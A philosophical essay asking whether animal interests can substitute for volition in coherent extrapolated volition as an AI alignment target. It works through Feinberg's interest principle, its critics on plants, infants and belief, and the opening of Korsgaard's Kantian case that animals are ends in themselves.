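# Interests in Place of a Will: The Moral Standing of Animals and Extrapolated Volition

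## What does it mean to lack a will, and why does it matter for an extrapolated target?

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI with this aim would work out what human beings would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer, and it would act on those wishes where they agree. It would not simply carry out people's orders or apply a moral code that its programmers had chosen.

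Extrapolated volition is hard to apply to animals. A dog wants things, some of them bad for it, but it is hard to say what a dog would want after long reflection, because dogs, as far as anyone can tell, do not reflect on their wants. Many philosophers think animals matter morally in their own right, which makes it harder to accept that the proposal simply doesn't cover them. Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, and Christine Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, argue on different grounds that an animal has a good of its own, meaning a welfare distinct from its usefulness to others. If they are right, an AI that consults only volitions may have nothing to consult for some beings that matter morally.

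An obvious fix is to consult the animal's interests instead. To judge whether that works, we need to distinguish moral standing, interest, will and volition, which people often confuse in ordinary speech.

### Standing and interests

A being has moral standing when it counts morally for its own sake. A dog has standing, for example, if its own pain is a reason not to kick it. Other objections to kicking the dog, such as that it upsets the owner or that people who kick dogs grow rougher with other people, could be sound even if the dog had no standing.

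Philosophers disagree about what follows from having moral standing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains. For utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, standing means that a being's welfare counts toward that total. Others hold that there are reasons to act for a being's sake that may conflict with maximizing total welfare, and that anyone who disregards them without justification *wrongs* that being. Someone who scratches a car, by contrast, damages the car but wrongs only its owner. Feinberg and Korsgaard both write about what people owe to animals, so "standing" here has the stronger meaning, in which a being has standing only if people can wrong it.

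An interest is something a being has a stake in, so that its life goes better or worse depending on how that thing turns out. A dog scratching at the door to go out has an interest in getting outside on almost any theory, since it wants to and will soon be uncomfortable if it stays in. It is less clear whether the dog also has an interest in next week's vaccination, which it knows nothing about and will resist, because there is no agreement on what counts as having a stake. Feinberg holds that interests are made up of a being's wishes, urges and aims, and that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have or can have interests, which includes dogs. In a passage reproduced in *Joel Feinberg (1926-2004) on Animal Rights* (2008), he credits many of the higher animals with "appetites, conative urges, and rudimentary purposes" ("conative" means related to wanting and striving), and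 he identifies their welfare with the satisfaction of these taken together.

### The will, in a demanding sense

A woman who gave up smoking last month and wants a cigarette feels a pull, much as the dog does. But she can also notice the pull and wonder whether to give in.

To explain the difference, Korsgaard, building on Immanuel Kant, says that every action joins an incentive to a principle. The incentive is a perception or thought of an object as attractive or repellent in a particular way, and the principle determines what the agent does about objects of that kind. A cat sees a small scurrying thing as something to chase. Its principles are its instincts, and Korsgaard uses "instinct" broadly enough to include what an animal learns. For example, a puppy that has met a porcupine sees porcupines from then on as things to avoid. She calls this ability to learn intelligence and distinguishes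 it from reason. Like the cat, a rational animal is aware of the object as desirable, but she is also aware *that she desires it* and that she is inclined to act as a result. She can then ask of her inclination, "But should I?", and she has to answer somehow, even if only by going along with it.

"Will" here means rational self-government, the capacity to step back from one's impulses and decide, for reasons, which to act on.

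A dog that has learned not to scratch the door will sometimes stand there trembling and not scratch. According to Korsgaard, in an animal without reason one response gives way to a stronger one, as scratching gives way to the fear of a scolding, whereas a rational animal can hold back because she judges that she ought to. These can look alike from the outside, so we should be cautious about declaring that a given species has no will. Korsgaard believes that the line falls between human beings and the other animals, but she treats this as an empirical matter and allows that some other species may turn out to be rational, or that her categories may be too coarse. The argument therefore concerns whichever animals lack a will. If chimpanzees can ask "But should I?", they have a will, as the smoker does.

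Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, drew a similar line based on desires about desires. He compares two addicts who both crave a drug. One wants the craving not to move him, and when it does, he feels that it moves him against his will. It has never occurred to the other to care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls a creature like the second addict a wanton. According to a Pomona College summary for students, wantons include all non-human animals, young children and some adults. Frankfurt still grants that members of other species have desires and motives and make choices, and that some even appear to deliberate.

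Frankfurt's vocabulary can mislead. He uses "will" for whichever desire moves a creature to act, so the dog at the door has one. A "second-order volition" is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you, which is not what Yudkowsky means by volition. Looser uses are also common. Greenspan, a philosopher who discusses Frankfurt's work, takes "the will" as short for general decision-making capacities. In a statement of his position that appears in the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), Tom Regan, a well-known defender of animal rights, credits some animals with "volitional capacities" and says that they plan and intend. All of this is consistent with the claim that a dog lacks a will in the demanding sense, which means only that it does not judge its own impulses. It may still want, fear and enjoy things, and pursue what it wants with some cunning.

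### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses wrongly that it is in A, so he asks for box A. His *decision* is for box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting his *volition*. Volition is what someone would want if their decision were free of ignorance and error.

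Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A, the one he asked for, doesn't help him, and doesn't choose between them. Fred would be happier on opening box B. He would predictably look back and wish he had taken B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and picked A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Had he known where it was, he would have chosen B. The first reason concerns how Fred fares, and something like it could be true of a dog. The others concern Fred as someone who chooses and reviews his choices. The difference doesn't matter in Fred's case, because all the reasons favor the same box.

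The diamond is an easy case because knowing where it is would hardly change Fred. Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument first, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. This measure assumes that the subject is someone to whom one can explain things.

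CEV applies this treatment to humanity as a whole. In Yudkowsky's words it is "our wish if we knew more", followed by a string of further conditions:

- **"Knew more"**: the AI corrects people's wishes for factual mistakes and gaps, as with Fred's guess about the diamond.
- **"Thought faster"**: it follows a wish to where more time or more brainpower would take it, as when an extra week of thought would show someone a simpler way to reach a banana.
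- **"Were more the people we wished we were"**: it discounts desires that a person would disown, such as Fred's wish to kill a man called Steve out of a hatred that Fred himself thinks no reason for killing.
- **"Had grown up farther together"**: it models people as they would develop in one another's company, and not alone in a padded cell.
- **"Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges"**: where it cannot predict what humanity would decide, it leaves the options open.
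- **"Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere"**: it looks for strong agreement and not a bare majority, so that a firm wish of 10% of people might block a weak and muddled one of 60%.
- **"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated"**: it takes into account only those desires that a person would want it to take into account.
- **"Interpreted as we wish that interpreted"**: the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if that is what the extrapolated wishes favour.

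"We" are the human beings now alive, who make up the *extrapolation base*, the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky would let the majority of extrapolated human volitions decide whether chimpanzees should join later. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, discusses why the base should not include all mammals from the start. Part of the answer is that people can care about an animal's welfare without giving its extrapolated wishes a share in deciding the future. Under CEV, protection for animals would come from people who want it. According to Arbital, even a small minority with strong feelings would probably be enough, since few others would gain much from hurting animals.

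Extrapolated human volitions may include concern for animals, but an animal's good would then reach the AI only through what humans wish for it. This is uncomfortably close to saying that kicking a dog is wrong because it upsets the owner. A defender of CEV can reply that if animals do count for their own sake, better-informed people would come to see it, so human volitions may be a way to discover that animals count without being the reason they do. But animals would still depend on people making that discovery, and on enough people caring about it.

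### Whose good counts, and who has the say

The word "volition" covers two things in the story of the boxes. Fred is the person the helper is trying to benefit, so his good counts. Fred's own judgment, once he has the facts, also determines what would benefit him. If he turned out to prefer an empty box, an empty box would benefit him. But whose good counts is a separate question from who has the authority to say what that good is.

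Yudkowsky gives Fred a good deal of authority when the helper is another human. If Fred says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles it, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over his protests. Yudkowsky's reasons concern the helper's failings, since he thinks people are bad at extrapolating one another and much too fond of interfering for someone's own good. A Kantian would add that the decision was Fred's to make, however good the helper's guesses. Whether we accept this addition affects what an animal can lose when someone else decides for it. Yudkowsky does not apply the rule unchanged to an AI. Under CEV, an improved Fred has the last word. It is still Fred's word in a way, because the improvements start from his own mind and are meant to be ones he would want.

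Korsgaard thinks that Kant ran together two senses of being an end in itself. It can mean being a source of claims that others must recognise, or being able to give those claims the force of law. The two are easy to confuse in a reflective adult, who has both features. On her reading, Kant held that only a being with a will, able to lay down laws for itself and others, can place anyone under an obligation, and that only such a being is an end in itself, with worth beyond its use. In *Précis of fellow creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022), she later described the two senses as a passive aspect of how people regard themselves, as creatures whose good is worth pursuing, and an active one, as legislators. One can accept this distinction without deciding whether her argument from it to the standing of animals works.

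A seven-year-old has full moral status on the usual view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, yet adults may overrule her in some respects for her own good. Yudkowsky likewise lists parents and children as an exception to his rule about Fred. But a child will normally grow into someone who can look back and judge whether her parents were right. Korsgaard considers this part of what the child is, since an infant is a being at a certain stage of life and not a different kind of being. Yudkowsky is less sure that extrapolation could rely on this. He points out that the future adult is not in the mind of a six-month-old, and that genes and parents set the infant on that course.

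A dog will never look back in this way. Suppose the one at the door wants to go out at dusk, but the garden gate is open and there is a busy road beyond it, so its owner keeps it in. The dog's good counts, if Feinberg and Korsgaard are right, and it is the owner's reason for keeping the door shut. The owner can learn something about that good from the whining. But the dog can't understand the argument about the traffic and still disagree, so somebody else has to decide. Feinberg gives an example in which one party's interests count and another decides. When someone leaves money in trust for a dog, the dog is the beneficiary, and the trustee's job is to look out for its interests.

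The dog may still have some say. Sebo (2019), reviewing Korsgaard's book on animals, describes her as holding that rational beings endorse what is good for them explicitly and other sentient beings endorse it implicitly. A dog that heads for the garden every evening is in some sense endorsing the garden. It is not obvious how much authority that endorsement has, if any.

Both a person's volition and an animal's interests give an AI somebody to benefit, but only the volition also determines what would benefit them. Others have to find out what the animal's interests are and how much they weigh against a person's considered wish. The animal might lose something if its own choices matter apart from the good they do it. Relying on interests might also undermine the purpose of the target, because Yudkowsky turned to volition so that no programmer would have to write down what is good for everyone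 else. Can interests replace volition, and what would be lost if they did?

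## What is Feinberg's interest principle, and does it draw the line in the right place?

An animal's interests could take the place of a volition only if the animal has interests, and when Feinberg wrote his 1974 essay, not everyone agreed that animals do. The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey had argued in *Rights* (1965) that they have none. Feinberg's essay was about rights, and he defined a right as a claim to something and against someone that either the law or an enlightened conscience recognizes. He wanted to know which beings the idea of a right applies to. It applies to a normal adult but not to a rock, since calling a rock unworthy of rights makes no more sense than calling it worthy. Animals are among the doubtful cases, along with plants, the dead and people not yet born.

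### From claims to interests

One old argument, made by the legal scholar John Chipman Gray, is that animals have no rights because they have no duties. Feinberg agrees that they have no duties, because an animal cannot make a promise, enter a contract or learn what its responsibilities are. In *Human Duties and Animal Rights* (1978), he returns to the point with the example of a well-trained dog that whines and presses its belly to the floor after misbehaving, which people often take for remorse. He thinks the dog has learned to connect falling short of a standard with its owner's displeasure, without understanding why the standard exists. He attributes this to shortcomings of reason and will. But it does not follow that the dog has no rights, since people might owe something to a being that owes them nothing.

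Feinberg's argument that animals can have rights goes as follows:

1. A right is a claim, and animals cannot make claims for themselves. They can't go to court, or understand that someone has violated their rights.
2. Infants can't do these things either, yet they have rights, which other people claim on their behalf.
3. So a being that cannot claim its rights may still have them, provided that someone else can represent it.
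4. McCloskey objects that to represent a being is always to represent its interests, and that animals have no interests. Nobody can represent them, then, and they can have no rights.
5. Feinberg accepts that nobody can represent a being without interests.
6. He denies that animals have none, since many of them want things and pursue them.
7. So many animals are beings that can have rights.

Critics had attacked the third step, arguing that an animal cannot hire, instruct or dismiss a lawyer. Gray held that people who go to court over cruelty to animals carry out their own will or the state's. Feinberg replied in 1978 that some representatives, such as trustees, act on their own judgment of a client's interests rather than relaying the client's decisions. An animal can have this sort of representative without having a will, making decisions or clearly understanding its situation, as long as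 it has interests. Feinberg therefore already had the idea that interests can be enough where there is no will, though he was thinking of courts and legacies.

The objection in the fourth step is McCloskey's, but in *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations* (1974), another version of the essay, Feinberg admits that he has reconstructed it. McCloskey did not think that animals were like stones, but he preferred the word "welfare" for them because "interests" suggests what is, or ought to be, a being's concern. The disagreement is more than verbal because, on McCloskey's argument, whether a being has interests or only welfare determines whether it can have a representative. Feinberg therefore needs an account of what interests are.

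### The Taj Mahal and the cat's inheritance

Feinberg arrives at his account by asking why a mere thing can't have rights. The Taj Mahal is precious and would decay without care, and some people may even have a duty to maintain it. But they maintain it for the sake of a nation's pride and the pleasure of people who love art, not for the building's own sake. Someone could damage the Taj Mahal, but in Feinberg's view no one could hurt it or do it a kindness, because nothing that happens to it is good or bad for *it*.

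He suspects that this is because mere things have no conative life, which for him includes conscious wishes, desires and hopes; urges and impulses; unconscious drives, aims and goals; and "latent tendencies, direction of growth, and natural fulfillments". Interests, he says, "must be compounded somehow out of conations". He doesn't say how, except that an animal's welfare is the integrated satisfaction of its appetites and purposes. Integration matters because satisfying one appetite can frustrate all the others for days, as when a dog eats a whole chocolate cake.

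The trustee of money left to a cat is more than a caretaker of this sort, since he works for the cat itself.

From these examples Feinberg draws what he calls the interest principle, which holds that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests. Feinberg argues that a right-holder must be someone others can represent, and no one can act on behalf of a being without interests. He adds that a right-holder must itself be able to benefit, and a being without interests has nothing to gain or lose. The second reason seems more basic, because a representative can act for a client only if some outcomes are better for the client than others.

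Both reasons, if sound, support only half of the principle, that nothing without interests can have rights. The word "precisely" also commits Feinberg to the converse, that anything with interests is the kind of being that can have rights, and several philosophers reject that. In *Do animals have rights?*, Cohen (1997) argues that a right, unlike an interest, is a valid claim that a moral agent makes or could make, so animals cannot have rights whatever their interests. McCloskey, in a passage reproduced in *H. J. McCloskey on Animal Rights* (2010), similarly requires a capacity for moral judgment and self-determination. He finds the evidence that any animal has it "decidedly unfavourable", although he thinks that the rationality of chimpanzees and monkeys justifies demands for their better treatment. In *Defending Animals by Appeal to Rights*, a reply to James Rachels's case for animal rights,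 VanDeVeer (1976) also doubts that having an interest is enough to give a being a right.

McCloskey includes beings that have the moral capacities only potentially. This covers a healthy infant but not an adult with a severe and incurable mental disability, who, as Feinberg says, can still claim decent treatment through a proxy. A defender of the moral-capacity view could reply that such an adult belongs to a kind whose members normally have the capacities. But then rights come from belonging to the kind, and it's hard to see why they should if the capacities were what mattered.

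Feinberg's own view of rights creates another difficulty. In 1978 he described a right as something its holder can stand on and insist upon without embarrassment, which horses don't do. Wellman (2005), in *Feinberg's Two Concepts of Rights*, argues that Feinberg's theory of what rights are is in tension with his account of who can have them. He thinks Feinberg uses two competing concepts of a right, both attractive, and has to choose between them. The choice matters less for moral standing, because even if we reserve the word "right" for beings that can insist on things, people can still treat a horse well or badly for its own sake, provided that it has a good of its own.

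### Being able to have rights, and having them

The principle concerns which beings *can* have rights. Feinberg points out that someone could accept that animals can have rights and still, without contradiction, treat them all as pests. To conclude that a dog does have a right to humane treatment, we must add the moral premise that unkindness would wrong the dog itself. Someone who thinks she ought to be kind to dogs only because an authority she obeys commands it, or because her conscience would trouble her otherwise, has not accepted that premise. Feinberg suspects that most people already accept it, and that they hesitate to speak of rights only because they are confused about the word.

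Feinberg takes the premise no further in 1974, but four years later he argues for it. People avoid causing one another needless pain because they think pain is bad in itself, and nobody can sincerely doubt this in their own case. If pain is bad just because it is pain, then an equally severe toothache is equally bad in a man and in a lion. Feinberg thinks that limiting moral rules to human beings amounts to loyalty to one's own species, which is no better as a moral reason than loyalty to one's own race. He concludes that every creature capable of suffering has a right against cruelty, meaning pain inflicted without a good enough reason. But a utilitarian can agree that the lion's pain is as bad as the man's and still deny that anyone owes the lion anything.

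Feinberg is much less generous about killing. In 1974 he finds it "implausible" to give individual animals "a right to life on the human model", and he thinks that people may normally kill them if they do it humanely and for a legitimate purpose. The 1978 essay allows animals some claim to life. This claim makes it wrong to kill a horse or a dog for thoughtless amusement, even painlessly, but almost any decent human purpose overrides it, including food, skins and hygiene. He explains this partly by saying that people have stronger duties to those close to them, and animals are not close. He also thinks that people may value a human life for its humanity rather than for the bare fact that it is a life. But he admits that this preference would be mere bias toward one's own species unless someone could say which human characteristics make the difference, and he doesn't say which do. So a being's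 interests make it capable of having rights, but they don't settle what those rights are or how much they weigh.

### Species, the dead, the unborn and the unconscious

After animals, Feinberg tries the principle on harder cases, and is prepared to modify it, though as little as possible. Individual elephants can have interests, but their species cannot, because it has no wants or beliefs, so nobody can owe it survival. He still thinks that saving a species may be more important than saving one animal, and in 1974 he explains this by a duty to future human beings. By 1978 he doubts that this is enough. Our descendants would probably feel only a little sorry about the loss of elephants, much as we feel about dinosaurs, and letting elephants die out seems far worse than such mild regret would explain. He then appeals to humanity's role as the planet's guardian. A list of interests would leave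 out some of what Feinberg himself cares about, but this doesn't refute the principle, which was never an account of every duty.

Feinberg admits that his principle can barely accommodate the dead. A corpse has no interests, yet people think they owe it to the dead to keep promises made to them. Feinberg suggests that some interests survive a person's death, such as an interest in who inherits one's property or in keeping a good name. He imagines someone spreading lies about him in a remote part of the country without his ever finding out. He thinks this would still injure him, because he has an interest in his reputation itself and not only in avoiding hurt feelings. If he is right, a person's interests can be harmed without the person ever noticing.

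Feinberg thinks we have duties to future generations now, before their interests exist. Nobody knows who will be alive in five hundred years, but whoever they are, they will have an interest in fertile soil and fresh air, which people alive now can damage. He compares them to shadowy figures in the distance. If we can tell that the figures are human, we have a duty not to throw bombs at them, even if we can't tell who they are. But future people's rights depend on their coming to exist, and he finds no reason to think that they have a right to come into existence. If humanity died out because everyone converted to a religion that forbade sex, he would call it a tragedy, but one that violated nobody's rights. He treats a fetus in much the same way. Other people can protect its future interests now, but he sees no basis for an unconditional right to be born.

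Feinberg expects his verdict on irreversibly unconscious patients to shock readers. While there is hope of a cure, people may regard an unconscious patient as having an interest in recovery. Once there is none, he argues, the patient no longer has interests, and whoever manages the money for his care is a mere custodian, like the people who look after the Taj Mahal. Others may still have reasons to keep him alive, and they may have promised to follow instructions he left when he was well, but they cannot be acting for his present good. On this view a healthy dog can have rights but a permanently unconscious human cannot, so Feinberg's line, whatever its faults, does not simply separate humans from other animals.

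### Plants and the need for belief

Feinberg says that plants have no interests, even though his own list of what makes up a conative life includes direction of growth and natural fulfillment. An acorn has a direction of growth if anything does, and an oak in full leaf looks like a good example of natural fulfillment. Feinberg also grants that plants are not mere things, and that Aristotle and Aquinas credited trees with natural ends.

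His reason is that an interest "presupposes at least rudimentary cognitive equipment". He argues that interests are made up of desires and aims, and that a desire involves something like belief. A creature wants a thing either for some feature the thing seems to have or as a means to something else. A dog that wants the biscuit tin down from the shelf expects there to be biscuits in it. If a creature came into existence "wound up" to go after something, with no idea what it was, Feinberg would not call that a desire. Trees have tendencies of this kind but no desires, and therefore no interests.

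But then it's unclear why Feinberg included tendencies and directions of growth on the list. If they can't make up an interest without belief, their absence doesn't explain why the Taj Mahal has no interests. Perhaps he meant to list everything that mere things lack, and thought that only some of those features make up interests. That would remove the inconsistency, but the case against plants having interests would then depend entirely on the requirement of belief.

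He also tries to explain away ordinary talk about what plants need. A car needs gas in the sense that it won't run without it, but an empty tank is "no tragedy" for the car. A child needs a meal in the further sense that going without would be bad for the child. Feinberg puts plants with the car, because he thinks they get their functions from human interests. His example is a gardener who pinches the dead flowers off a bush before they can form seeds, so that it flowers again. People say that the bush is flourishing, although the gardener has frustrated its own propensity to produce seeds. Feinberg says that people's interest in the bush is what is really thriving.

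This example seems to count against him. If the gardener has frustrated the bush's own propensity, then the bush has one, whatever gardeners want. Nobody assigned a function to an oak in a forest no one has ever visited, yet if it dies in a drought, something has gone wrong by a standard that belongs to oaks. The remark about tragedy helps Feinberg more. Although something has gone wrong with the oak, it's still unclear whether anything has gone wrong for it.

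In *Feinberg on What Sorts of Beings Can Have Rights* (1976), Tom Regan objected that Feinberg's reasons for the principle require only that a right-holder have a good of its own, and that Feinberg had not shown that a being without desires can't have one. Kenneth Goodpaster went further in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978). Trees maintain and heal themselves, so he found it hard to deny that they have an interest in staying alive, and he proposed that being alive is enough for a being to deserve moral consideration. He treated whether a tree has rights, and how much it should count, as separate questions.

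Later writers have defended similar views. Attfield, in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, responds to Frederik Kaufman, who holds that only beings capable of preferences have interests. Attfield agrees that a capacity for preferences is enough to have interests, but he thinks a capacity for health is enough too, so that plants have interests and artifacts don't. He adds that if he is right, even the good of human beings consists of more than their mental states and the objects of those states. Kallhoff (2022), in *Plants in Ethics*, describes flourishing as a condition that plants achieve by their own strategies, and rejects the thesis that only what is akin to persons belongs to the moral universe.

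Feinberg could concede a good deal of this. He says himself that "flourish" applied literally to plants before anyone applied it to people. A plant can literally be healthy or sick without its health giving anyone a reason to act for the plant's sake. The dispute is over whether its health does give such a reason, and neither side argues much for its view. Joseph Moore complains that Peter Singer hardly defends his claim that only a being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests, and calls the restriction as arbitrary as the speciesism that Singer condemns.

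Moore's complaint is fair, but if healing and growth are enough to give plants an interest in staying alive, an irreversibly unconscious patient has one too, since the patient also heals, fights infection and grows hair. Feinberg draws the same parallel when he argues that if redwoods cannot have rights, neither can these patients. Some people will welcome the idea that the patients have an interest in staying alive, because Feinberg's verdict on them is so hard to accept. Others will ask who would benefit if doctors kept the body going for another ten years, and anyone troubled by that question has the same reason to ask who benefits from keeping the oak alive.

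### A newborn in pain

The belief requirement raises a more serious problem for newborn babies. Feinberg supposes that a newborn's consciousness is a "blooming, buzzing confusion" and that a baby in its first hours may lack even the rudimentary equipment that interests require. He bases most of its rights on the interests it will soon have. But he adds that newborns can feel pain, and "this alone may be sufficient ground for ascribing both an interest and a right".

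These two claims conflict, because if interests require something like belief, a being without it has no interest in relief from pain. Feinberg could withdraw the remark about pain and rely on future interests alone. But an infant born in pain with a condition that will kill it within the hour will never have beliefs. On this view it would have no interest in relief, and a doctor who gave it morphine could only be doing so for someone else's sake, which is very hard to accept. Alternatively, he could say that flinching from pain already involves a primitive sort of belief. But then nearly everything that feels would pass the test, and requiring belief would add almost nothing to requiring feeling. It seems simpler to say that the capacity to suffer is enough for having interests.

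Some of what Feinberg says elsewhere supports this repair. One of his points about trees is that nobody can be kind or cruel to them because they cannot feel pleasure or pain, which excludes trees without mentioning belief. In 1978 he says that the right against cruelty depends only on the capacity for suffering, although in the same essay he still holds that interests involve wants and that wants need some cognition.

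In that essay, Feinberg sketches a different argument as a possible basis for an animal's claim to life. Every animal, like every living organism, strives to stay alive. He cites a school of philosophers, including William James, for whom every drive, even an unconscious tendency or direction of growth, is a demand that it would be good to satisfy, other things being equal. But if such a demand gives an animal's life some value, it is hard to see why it would not do the same for an oak's. Suffering is a safer basis for him, though it supports a right against cruelty much better than a claim to life.

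### Frey and the locked door

Feinberg's belief requirement also leaves his view open to the objection that animals have no beliefs. Raymond Frey makes this objection in *Interests and Rights* (1980). Like Feinberg, he links interests to desires and desires to beliefs, but he also links beliefs to language. On his account, as described in MDWiki's article *Raymond Frey*, to say that the cat believes the door is locked is to say that the cat holds the sentence "The door is locked" to be true. Frey sees no reason to think that creatures without language, including human infants, entertain sentences. He concludes that animals have no interests.

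Feinberg need not accept that belief requires language. He asks only for something like belief, and allows that "some sort of brute expectation" may be enough. A cat that finds the front door shut and goes round to the back seems to have that, whether or not it has any sentences in mind. MDWiki also objects that a creature might have beliefs without having the concept of a belief, and that humans could not have developed language unless they already had some beliefs.

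The argument about animal belief has continued since. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, attribute it mainly to disagreement about what a belief is. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, among others, have argued that animals lack beliefs because they lack language, whereas followers of Jerry Fodor think an animal might have an inner "language of thought" without a public one. *Animal Minds* calls the view that belief and desire require language "lingualism", and treats it as a claim about concepts that its defenders make a priori. If so, experiments on animals could not refute it. A dog's moral standing arguably should not depend on settling this dispute.

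Frey accepts that animals are conscious and suffer. In a passage from the same book, reproduced in *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (2008), he protests at critics who took him to mean that factory farming causes animals no suffering. He says that animals lack the reflective awareness that lets people see their experiences and acts as their own. On his view, then, a pig with a broken leg suffers but has no interest in the suffering ending. Someone could define "interest" that way, but we could then no longer tell from the pig's lack of an interest whether anything is at stake for it. The reflective awareness Frey describes seems closer to what a will requires than to what an interest requires. The smoker needs it to ask whether she should give in to her craving, but the craving can be unpleasant without it.

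### Two senses of "interest"

Some of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "interest", which Regan used against McCloskey in *McCloskey on why animals cannot have rights* (1976). A person takes an interest in something when she wants it or cares about it, and something is in her interest when it does her good. A smoker may want a cigarette that is bad for her, and next week's vaccination is in a dog's interest even though the dog takes no interest in it. VanDeVeer likewise separates having interests from being interested in things.

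A trustee mainly needs to know what is in the client's interest, so McCloskey would have to show that nothing is ever good for an animal in this sense. That claim is much harder to believe than the claim that animals take no interest in their long-term affairs. Regan later denied that human and animal welfare differ in kind. In his statement for the National Humanities Center, he stipulates that "animal" means a mentally normal mammal of a year or more, but adds that he sees abundant reason to include birds and that fish may qualify too.

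Frey thought that this sense of "interest" let in too much. Running without oil is bad for a tractor, so oil would be in the tractor's interest, and nobody wants to give tractors rights. Feinberg's distinction between kinds of need helps here. A tractor needs oil to work, but it makes no difference to the tractor whether it works. But if the dog catches the disease, it will feel ill and be unable to do most of what it likes doing.

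Feinberg's account of an animal's welfare connects the two senses and explains why vaccination is in a dog's interest. The disease would frustrate the dog's appetites and purposes, even if the dog has no opinion about vaccines. His account needs only to count pain and pleasure alongside wants, whether or not the animal has any beliefs.

In the version of "interest" that survives, roughly, something is in a being's interest if it makes that being's life go better for it, whether or not the being wants the thing or knows about it. But only a being that can feel or want has interests, because nothing else has a life that goes better or worse for it. On this account, a dog has interests, and so does a newborn in its first hour. An animal too simple to have beliefs also has them if it feels something, though that may be hard to find out. Species have no interests, and neither do irreversibly unconscious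 patients, apart from any wishes they left behind. Trees have none either, though Attfield would disagree, and Feinberg has no argument that would force him to change his mind. Feinberg's line has moved from belief to feeling, so the standing of animals that feel no longer depends on the outcome of the dispute about language.

Feinberg's further moral premise still needs support. Someone might agree that a dog's life can go better or worse for the dog but ask why that should matter to them. Feinberg mostly relies on the person already agreeing that it does, whereas Korsgaard tries to derive that conclusion from how the person values their own good.

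## How does Korsgaard argue that animals are ends in themselves?

Korsgaard bases her argument on the ethics of Kant, who thought that animals were not ends in themselves. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he divides everything into persons and things. Rational beings are persons, whom nobody may use merely as a means. Beings without reason are things and have only relative worth, as means. In an essay on the beginnings of human history, Kant imagines a man telling a sheep for the first time that nature gave it its pelt for his use, not its own. Kant writes that the man then stopped regarding animals as fellow creatures, and at the same moment realized that he must not treat other people that way.

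### Kant on duties to animals

Kant's practical advice about animals was kinder than this suggests. He allowed people to kill animals, but only quickly and painlessly, and never for sport. He opposed painful experiments done out of mere curiosity when there was another way to find out. People could make animals work, but no harder than they would have to work themselves, and he harshly criticized owners who shot a horse or dog that was no longer useful. He sometimes told his students how the philosopher Leibniz carefully put a grub back on its tree after studying it. Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, points out that these rules require a kind of fairness as well as kindness, since a horse that has worked all its life has earned a comfortable retirement.

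But Kant thought that people owed all this to themselves, not to the horse, because cruelty to animals dulls the sympathy that helps people treat one another well. Korsgaard calls this explanation incoherent. If animals are enough like people for someone to be cruel to them, then whatever makes cruelty to people wrong also makes cruelty to animals wrong. Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, also asks why someone who rightly ignored the suffering of animals would be tempted to ignore that of people. Kant could probably answer this second point, since a habit of ignoring animals' cries of pain might spread to people even if it began reasonably.

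Kant had a better reason for denying that we have duties to animals. He held that "a human being has duties only to human beings", because having a duty to someone means being under the constraint of that person's will. This reason doesn't depend on how much animals suffer. For example, when Anna promises to meet Ben for lunch, she hands him the decision about whether she goes, and only he can release her from the promise.

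Most duties, such as the duty not to cheat people, don't begin with a promise. To explain them, Kant relied on the idea that moral laws get their authority from the wills of the rational beings who make them. When Anna judges that nobody may cheat others for money, she makes this a law for herself and everyone else. Ben makes the same law, so each can hold the other to it. Kant called the community of beings who make laws together in this way the kingdom of ends. A horse can't help make these laws or recognize them, so it seems unable to hold anybody to them.

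Korsgaard calls Kant's argument a reciprocity argument, and thinks it is better than some others of that kind. David Hume held that people owe justice only to those with roughly equal power. On his view, a small group that got control of a terrible weapon would no longer owe justice to anyone else. On Kant's view they still would, because nobody can claim freedom for herself without upholding everyone else's, however weak they are.

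Even so, Korsgaard finds a gap in Kant's reasoning. Kant starts from the claim that an animal can't place anyone under an obligation, not from the idea that its life is worth little, and concludes that it is not an end in itself. If people can have obligations to a being that makes no laws, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Korsgaard agrees with Kant that people have no direct insight into intrinsic value, even that of rational beings, so she can't simply assert that animals have it. Kant thought that a claim about value that goes beyond experience must be one that rational agents have to presuppose when they think or act. Korsgaard therefore has to show that anyone who makes choices is already committed to the value of animals. To do that, she first needs to explain what it is for an animal to have a good.

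### From functional good to final good

Korsgaard takes her theory of the good from Aristotle. A thing is in a functionally good condition when it can perform its function well, and whatever keeps it in that condition is functionally good for it. Riding the brakes is bad for a car in this sense. But people make cars for their own purposes, so when the brakes wear out, it's the driver who is worse off.

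Korsgaard describes a living thing as matter arranged so as to keep that arrangement going. Its materials are fragile and constantly wear out, so it replaces them by feeding, and it imposes the same arrangement on other matter by reproducing. Its function is therefore to survive and reproduce, and what is functionally good for it serves the organism itself. A wet summer is good for the weeds in a garden, even though the gardener wants them dead. Feinberg treated plants like cars in this respect, but Korsgaard sides with his critics.

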